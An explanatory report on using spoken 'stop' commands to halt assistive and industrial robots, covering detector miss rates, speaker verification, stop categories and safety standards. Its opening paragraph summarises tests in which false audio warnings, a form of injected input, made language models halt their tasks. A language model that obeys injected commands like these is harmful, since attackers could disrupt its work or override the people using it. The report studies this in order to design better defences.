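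Steinberg and Gal also tried to prevent unwanted halts by changing the prompt. An instruction to distrust all audio reduced halts for the five most effective phrases from 68% to 12%, but it also reduced the response to genuine hazards to below 7% in all four models. One model mostly acknowledged the warning instead of halting, and in 88% of trials it neither stopped nor continued its task. The text of a false warning can be identical to that of a real one, so the models had little basis for telling them apart. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking warnings outside the language model, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before the text reaches the model.

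### What does it cost to verify the speaker?

A simple stop-word detector halts the robot when any voice says "stop", including a prankster's or one on television. Speaker verification could prevent this by comparing each "stop" with earlier recordings of the authorised users. A neural network converts each recording, old or new, into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the software measures how similar the new list is to the earlier ones.

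Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, combine this check with a keyword detector by multiplying two scores:

final score = keyword score × voice score.

The voice score is

1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10c)),

where c is the similarity between the voices and is at most 1. Suppose that a user's "stop" has a keyword score of 0.95 but a voice similarity of only 0.6. The voice score is then 0.73 and the final score 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would keep moving even though the detector had clearly recognised the word.

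Hu and colleagues measured how many keywords their system missed when it wrongly accepted 1% of non-matching examples. On Warden's recordings of single words, it missed 36% when any voice counted and 50% when only the enrolled speaker's did. On an easier set of phrases from audiobooks, misses rose from 7% to 29%. Part of the increase occurs because the system must also reject the right word from the wrong person. This is difficult with short words, because less than a second of speech contains little information about a voice.

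Speaker verification is even harder when the user is afraid. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports average error rates of 8% for neutral speech, 19% for fearful speech and 20% for angry speech, at the threshold where wrongly rejected users and wrongly accepted strangers are equally common. In each case the reference recording had the same emotion as the test recording. A robot's user would normally record the reference while calm, which would probably make the match worse. *Improved Vocal Effort Transfer Vector Estimation for Vocal Effort-Robust Speaker Verification* (López-Espejo, Prieto and colleagues, 2023) also describes a significant loss of accuracy on shouted speech.

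If speaker verification rejected 19% of frightened users independently of the detector's own misses, it would lower a hit rate of 85% to about 69% and still accept about one stranger in five. The wake phrase can serve as the reference, so that nobody has to record a sample in advance. However, *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) found that such a check removed many other voices but also rejected a substantial fraction of genuine users, because the wake phrase was short and noisy.

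Speaker verification is therefore a poor condition for halting a robot near people, and it would also prevent visitors from stopping the robot. It is much better suited to requests for movement, where a wrongly rejected user can ask again. Anyone could then stop the robot, while starting it would require a recognised voice. A robot in a public place might need some protection against deliberate disruption, but its designers could first try limiting where strangers can come within range of its microphone.

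### Letting either path halt the robot

The detector and the model make different mistakes, so a designer can run both and let either one halt the robot. If their misses were independent, the combined miss rate would be

M = m_detector × m_model.

With miss rates of 15% and 20%, M is only 3%. But both paths usually receive sound from the same microphone. If it fails, they both miss every request, and if a motor drowns out the speaker, both are more likely to miss the same one. The formula that holds in every case is

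M = m_detector × c,

where c is the share of the detector's misses that the model also misses.

Suppose the detector misses 60% of requests during the noisiest tenth of the day and 10% at other times, while the model misses 80% and about 13%. Their average miss rates are still 15% and 20%, but together they miss 6% of requests, twice what the first formula predicts. During the noisy periods they miss 48%. An engineer should therefore measure c directly, by giving the model the recordings that the detector missed. A separate microphone near the user would lower c more effectively than a better model given the same poor signal.

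The second path helps most when people say something other than "stop", because the detector misses "wait" even in perfect silence. The next table uses the invented shares from the previous section, in which 70% of people say "stop". It assumes that the detector catches 90% of those requests and none of the others, and that the model catches 80% of both kinds, including half of the "stops" that the detector misses.

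| Design | "Stop" | Other wordings | All requests | Halt within a second of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 90% | 0% | 63% | 63% |
| Model only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Either may halt | 95% | 80% | 90.5% | 63% |

Letting the model halt the robot too raises the share of requests that eventually halt it from 63% to 90.5%, and nearly all of the gain comes from requests that use other wordings. It doesn't raise the share that halt the robot within a second, because the model path takes about three seconds in the earlier latency budget. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 1.5 metres in that time. The model's halts can keep a slow mistake from getting worse, such as an arm heading for the wrong shelf, but they often come too late for an arm already close to someone's face. A miss rate for the combined design is therefore meaningful only if it specifies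 how quickly the robot must halt.

False stops add up. If the detector causes F_detector false stops per hour and the model causes F_model, the robot makes up to

F = F_detector + F_model

false stops per hour, or slightly fewer if both sometimes react to the same sound. In Steinberg and Gal's tests without added warnings, models under the trusting prompt halted needlessly at fewer than 0.5% of decision points. That seems low, but a model that reviewed the situation every ten seconds would make 360 decisions an hour, so a rate of 0.5% would mean 1.8 false stops. Together with a detector that has one false alarm per hour, the robot could halt needlessly 22 times in an eight-hour day instead of 8.

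By the cost rule for thresholds, the additional catches might justify this, but people may not tolerate it. The designer could choose a milder response for when the model is unsure, such as slowing the arm. Requiring both paths to agree would remove most false stops but be much less safe. With the same miss rates of 15% and 20%, and independent misses, the robot would fail to halt for 32% of requests.

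### Who may restart the robot?

Once either the detector or the language model has halted the robot, the motion controller should keep it halted until a person deliberately releases it. Otherwise a late command from the model can undo the detector's halt. Suppose the user asks for a cup and says "stop" two seconds later. The detector halts the arm at once, but the model may still be processing the first request and send its movement command a second after the halt.

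Xiao and Cossovich's software for the wheelchair arm guards against this by checking every request before the arm acts on it and rejecting new movements while an interruption is active. The motion controller needs the same protection, because an action model may already have turned an approved request into a chunk of commands. A designer could number the halts and attach the current number to each command, so the controller discards any command with an older number.

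The release should be hard to trigger by accident. Saying "okay" releases the industrial arm that Sangchai and colleagues built, but that word is too common. A button within the user's reach would be better, or a phrase such as "Rudi, continue" for someone who can't press one. Speaker verification is useful here because the robot stays still if the check wrongly rejects the user. If the user can neither press a button nor pass the voice check, a caregiver needs a way to release the arm.

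The model can still make a false stop less disruptive. If it serves as the second check after a halt, it can ask whether to continue, and the user only has to confirm. It could also suggest a different next step, such as opening the gripper after "careful, my hand". Backing away is riskier because the arm can strike something behind it. When VITA-E switches tasks, for example, it reverses its stored movements to return to its starting position, which could be dangerous if somebody has since reached into that space. Any retreat after a halt is a new movement, so it should wait for the same deliberate release.

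## Can a spoken stop serve as an emergency stop?

A spoken stop cannot replace an emergency stop, but it can be a useful addition to one. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, defines the device that triggers them as "manually actuated". In heavy noise, a stop-word detector also misses more stops than even the lowest reliability level for safety functions allows. But voice may be the only way for someone who can't press a button to stop the robot.

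### Operational, protective and emergency stops

An **operational stop** halts a machine during normal use and leaves its motors powered. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, allows this when the work requires it, if the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. An ordinary stop control must cut power to the motors once they have stopped.

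A **protective stop** comes from a safety sensor, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger. In the humanoid work cell that Ding and colleagues built, the light curtain is the main protection and the emergency stop button only supplements it. Engineers can calculate how far from the hazard to place such a sensor:

S = K × T + C.

The required distance is K × T + C, where K is the speed at which a person might approach (1.6 metres per second when walking), T is the total time the robot needs to stop, and C allows for how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts. With a worst-case stopping time of 1.1 seconds, the distance is 1.76 metres plus C. This distance can't be calculated for a spoken stop, because nobody can set an upper limit on how long a person takes to notice a problem and speak. In the *Mirror Eyes* experiment, that took up to 12.7 seconds.

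An **emergency stop** is for situations where other protections have failed or don't apply. A person triggers it with a single action, and it overrides everything else the machine is doing. Both ISO 13850 and the EU Regulation treat it as a backup to guards and sensors, not a substitute for them.

A person triggers the wheelchair arm's spoken stop, as with an emergency stop. But it sends a halt command to the arm's control software and apparently leaves the motors powered, as an operational stop does.

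### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the motors lose power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Arm holding a cup | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cut at once | brakes lock the arm, or it sinks if it has none; a gripper that needs power to hold drops the cup | falls |
| 1 | cut once the robot has stopped | slows under control, then depends on its brakes and gripper as in category 0 | stops walking, then falls unless it has sat down or has support |
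| 2 | stays on | holds its position and the cup | stays standing while its balance software works |

Category 0 depends least on software, so it suits many factory machines. But the EU Regulation also requires that nothing a machine is holding should fall, so cutting the power is a poor choice for an arm holding hot coffee above someone's lap. Locking the joints with brakes also has a drawback, because an arm already pressing against a person would stay there. ISO 13850 therefore prohibits an emergency stop from interfering with functions that release trapped people.

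Hyundai Robotics' *Main Safety Functions*, part of a robot manual, warns that cutting motor power through the emergency stop causes fatigue that shortens the robot's life, and tells users to reserve it for emergencies. If a detector with eight false stops a day triggered the emergency stop, it would cut the power nearly 3,000 times a year. A controlled halt with the power on is a better response to a spoken "stop", at least at first. However, ISO 13850 lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so this kind of halt would not qualify as one even if a button triggered it.

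### Robots that fall without power

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their humanoid's controlled halt to category 1. The halt seems closer to category 2 as defined above, because the robot needs power to stay standing. A humanoid could perhaps meet category 1 by sitting or lying down before the power goes off, but that would take longer and need clear floor space.

Even a controlled halt can end in a fall if it begins at the wrong moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, describe the chance of success from a state x (the robot's posture and motion) as

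V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches a stable stance within T_max, with no fall or forbidden collision on the way).

They simulate many stops from different states and train a neural network to estimate V. The robot can then stop itself as soon as the estimate falls below a chosen limit. This could help with spoken stops, which may arrive in the middle of a step. False stops are also a bigger problem for a walking robot than for an arm, because halting can make it fall. If 1% of halts ended in a fall, eight false stops a day would cause a fall about every 12 days.

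The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. ISO is now working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active balancing. Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. ISO's *Robotics* page for the project lists the standard as a committee draft that applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so even the finished standard will not cover a humanoid in someone's home.

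### What the rules require

A stop-word detector can meet some of the requirements for an emergency stop, but not all of them.

| Requirement | Source | Can a stop-word detector meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| One human action triggers it | ISO 13850 | yes |
| The device is manually actuated | ISO 13850 | no |
| The control is clearly visible and quick to reach | EU Regulation | doubtful: a sign can tell people what to say, but there is no control to see |
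| It works at all times | both | no: noise can hide the word, and some robots ignore the microphone while they talk |
| The halt lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone doesn't restart the machine | both | yes, if the motion controller enforces it |

ANSI's *ISO 13850*, a summary by the US standards body, lists the possible emergency-stop triggers as a palm-operated push-button, a wire, a rope, a bar, a handle and a foot pedal without a protective cover. It does not list voice. The EU Regulation mentions spoken words under ergonomics, where it calls for some autonomous machines to be designed to respond appropriately to people. That supports voice control in general but does not make a spoken command an emergency stop.

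A technical reason for preferring physical switches is that they can stop a machine despite some electrical faults. A document on the European Commission's website recommends switches with "direct opening action", in which pressing the button forces the electrical contacts apart even if they have stuck together. Opening the circuit stops the machine, so a broken wire can stop it too. A stop-word detector, by contrast, has to produce a signal to halt the robot, and its software may be unable to distinguish a dead microphone from a quiet room.

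Designers can make the robot check for some failures of its stop-word detector. The detector could send the motion controller a regular signal while it is running, and the controller could halt the robot if the signal stops. Ding and colleagues' humanoid does this for its wireless link, with a time limit of at most 192 milliseconds. The robot could also play a short tone before it moves and check that the microphone picks it up. The camera-disconnection rule that Bajrami and colleagues tested follows the same principle, because their humanoid's camera is not safety-rated. These checks would not show whether the detector can recognise a particular person's voice.

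The EU Regulation may also make approval harder, because it prescribes stricter procedures for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether this includes a network that no longer changes after training. A detector that kept adapting to its owner's voice would more clearly be covered, so a manufacturer may prefer to train the detector once on the user's recordings and then leave it unchanged.

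Different robots also fall under different standards. For industrial robots, Mitsubishi Electric reports that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires an emergency stop and sets a reliability level for it. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, notes that the EU recognised the European version of ISO 10218 in September 2026, though under the directive that the new Regulation replaces. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of that standard, excludes healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments and consumer products, so the wheelchair arm would fall outside it. ISO's draft for balancing robots cites ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, as an example of the rules for mobile robots outside industry. Anyone designing a home robot would have to check the clauses on stopping in ISO 13482, and medical-device law may also apply to an assistive arm.

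### How reliable would it have to be?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. For functions that people seldom need, the lowest grade, safety integrity level 1, requires fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands. Level 3, which good industrial emergency stops reach, requires fewer than 1 in 1,000. The drone's detector misses about 1 stop word in 11 at 5 dB, 1 in 7 at 0 dB and 2 in 5 at −10 dB, so it would barely meet the level 1 limit in moderate noise and fail it in heavier noise.

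Existing tests on robots are too small to show whether a spoken stop can serve as an emergency stop. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10 with 95% confidence, a detector needs at least 29 successes in a row. The wheelchair arm's test had only 20. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 successes in a row, under conditions like those of actual use.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because these limits mainly concern equipment faults, such as a failed chip or a stuck contact. When a detector misses a quiet "stop", every part may be working as designed. A detector built from extremely reliable hardware could have an excellent calculated failure rate and still miss one shout in seven. It therefore needs a separate test of recognition as well as meeting the limit for faults.

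The "1 in 10" limit is also meant for functions needed at most about once a year, but a user might say "stop" twice a day. For functions in frequent use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety of machine controls, covers only frequent and continuous use (ISO, 2015). Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, from the button to the switches that cut the power, with a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. That is one in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. A detector that misses 15% of stops, on a robot that people stop twice in eight hours, would miss one about every 27 hours of operation.

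Two differences favour the spoken stop. First, a person can repeat a word that the detector missed, but pressing the button again usually doesn't free a stuck contact. Second, the button's failure rate covers only the times somebody presses it, so it excludes emergencies in which nobody can.

### When the user can't press a button

A person with paralysed arms who is alone with the robot can't press a button on the table. If the robot made 100 dangerous movements and the person said the right word each time, a detector with a hit rate of 85% could detect about 85 of the requests to stop. Leaving out the detector because it falls short of an emergency stop would make this person less safe. The EU Regulation also requires designers to allow for differences in operators' strength and to adapt controls to their likely users. That is a good reason to provide a spoken stop, but the robot must still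 meet the other requirements.

But the user's lack of an alternative doesn't make the remaining 15 misses any less dangerous. The first thing to look for is a switch the user can operate with a part of the body other than the hands. ANSI's list includes a foot pedal, so "manually actuated" evidently isn't limited to hands. A switch beside the head or under the chin seems much closer to the definition than a microphone, though it would still have to meet the other requirements.

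Such a switch also complements the detector because noise doesn't affect it. If the detector misses 15% of stops and the user fails to operate the switch 20% of the time, both fail in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases. This calculation assumes the two failures are independent, which is more reasonable here than for two systems that share a microphone. The real rate would be higher if a spasm or panic prevented the person from both speaking and moving their head.

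Some people cannot operate any switch reliably. Their robot has to be safe enough that a missed "stop" doesn't cause a serious injury, which means low speed, low force and a restricted range of movement near the face. Xiao and Cossovich similarly describe the spoken stop on their wheelchair arm as a layer above protections such as collision detection and limits on speed and force. A spoken stop adds the most when the user has changed their mind, because those protections react only to contact or an exceeded limit.

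### An added stop with a physical backup

A sensible design would use the spoken stop for a controlled halt that lasts until someone releases it. Power would stay on so that the arm holds the cup and the gripper can still open. The EU Regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls, which is another reason not to let a language model overrule the halt. A separate circuit could check that the joints have stopped and, on an arm with brakes, cut the power if they are still moving half a second later.

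The physical stop should work without the microphone, the detector or the computer that runs them. It should be within reach of caregivers and, with a suitable switch, the user. *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment*, a trade-press article, proposes keeping both kinds of stop in factories, where an operator's shout could shut down a machine but would not replace the buttons. In a home, the instructions should call the feature a "voice stop", not an "emergency stop". A family that believes it has an emergency stop may feel safe leaving the user alone with the arm, even though the detector might miss one call in seven in a noisy room.
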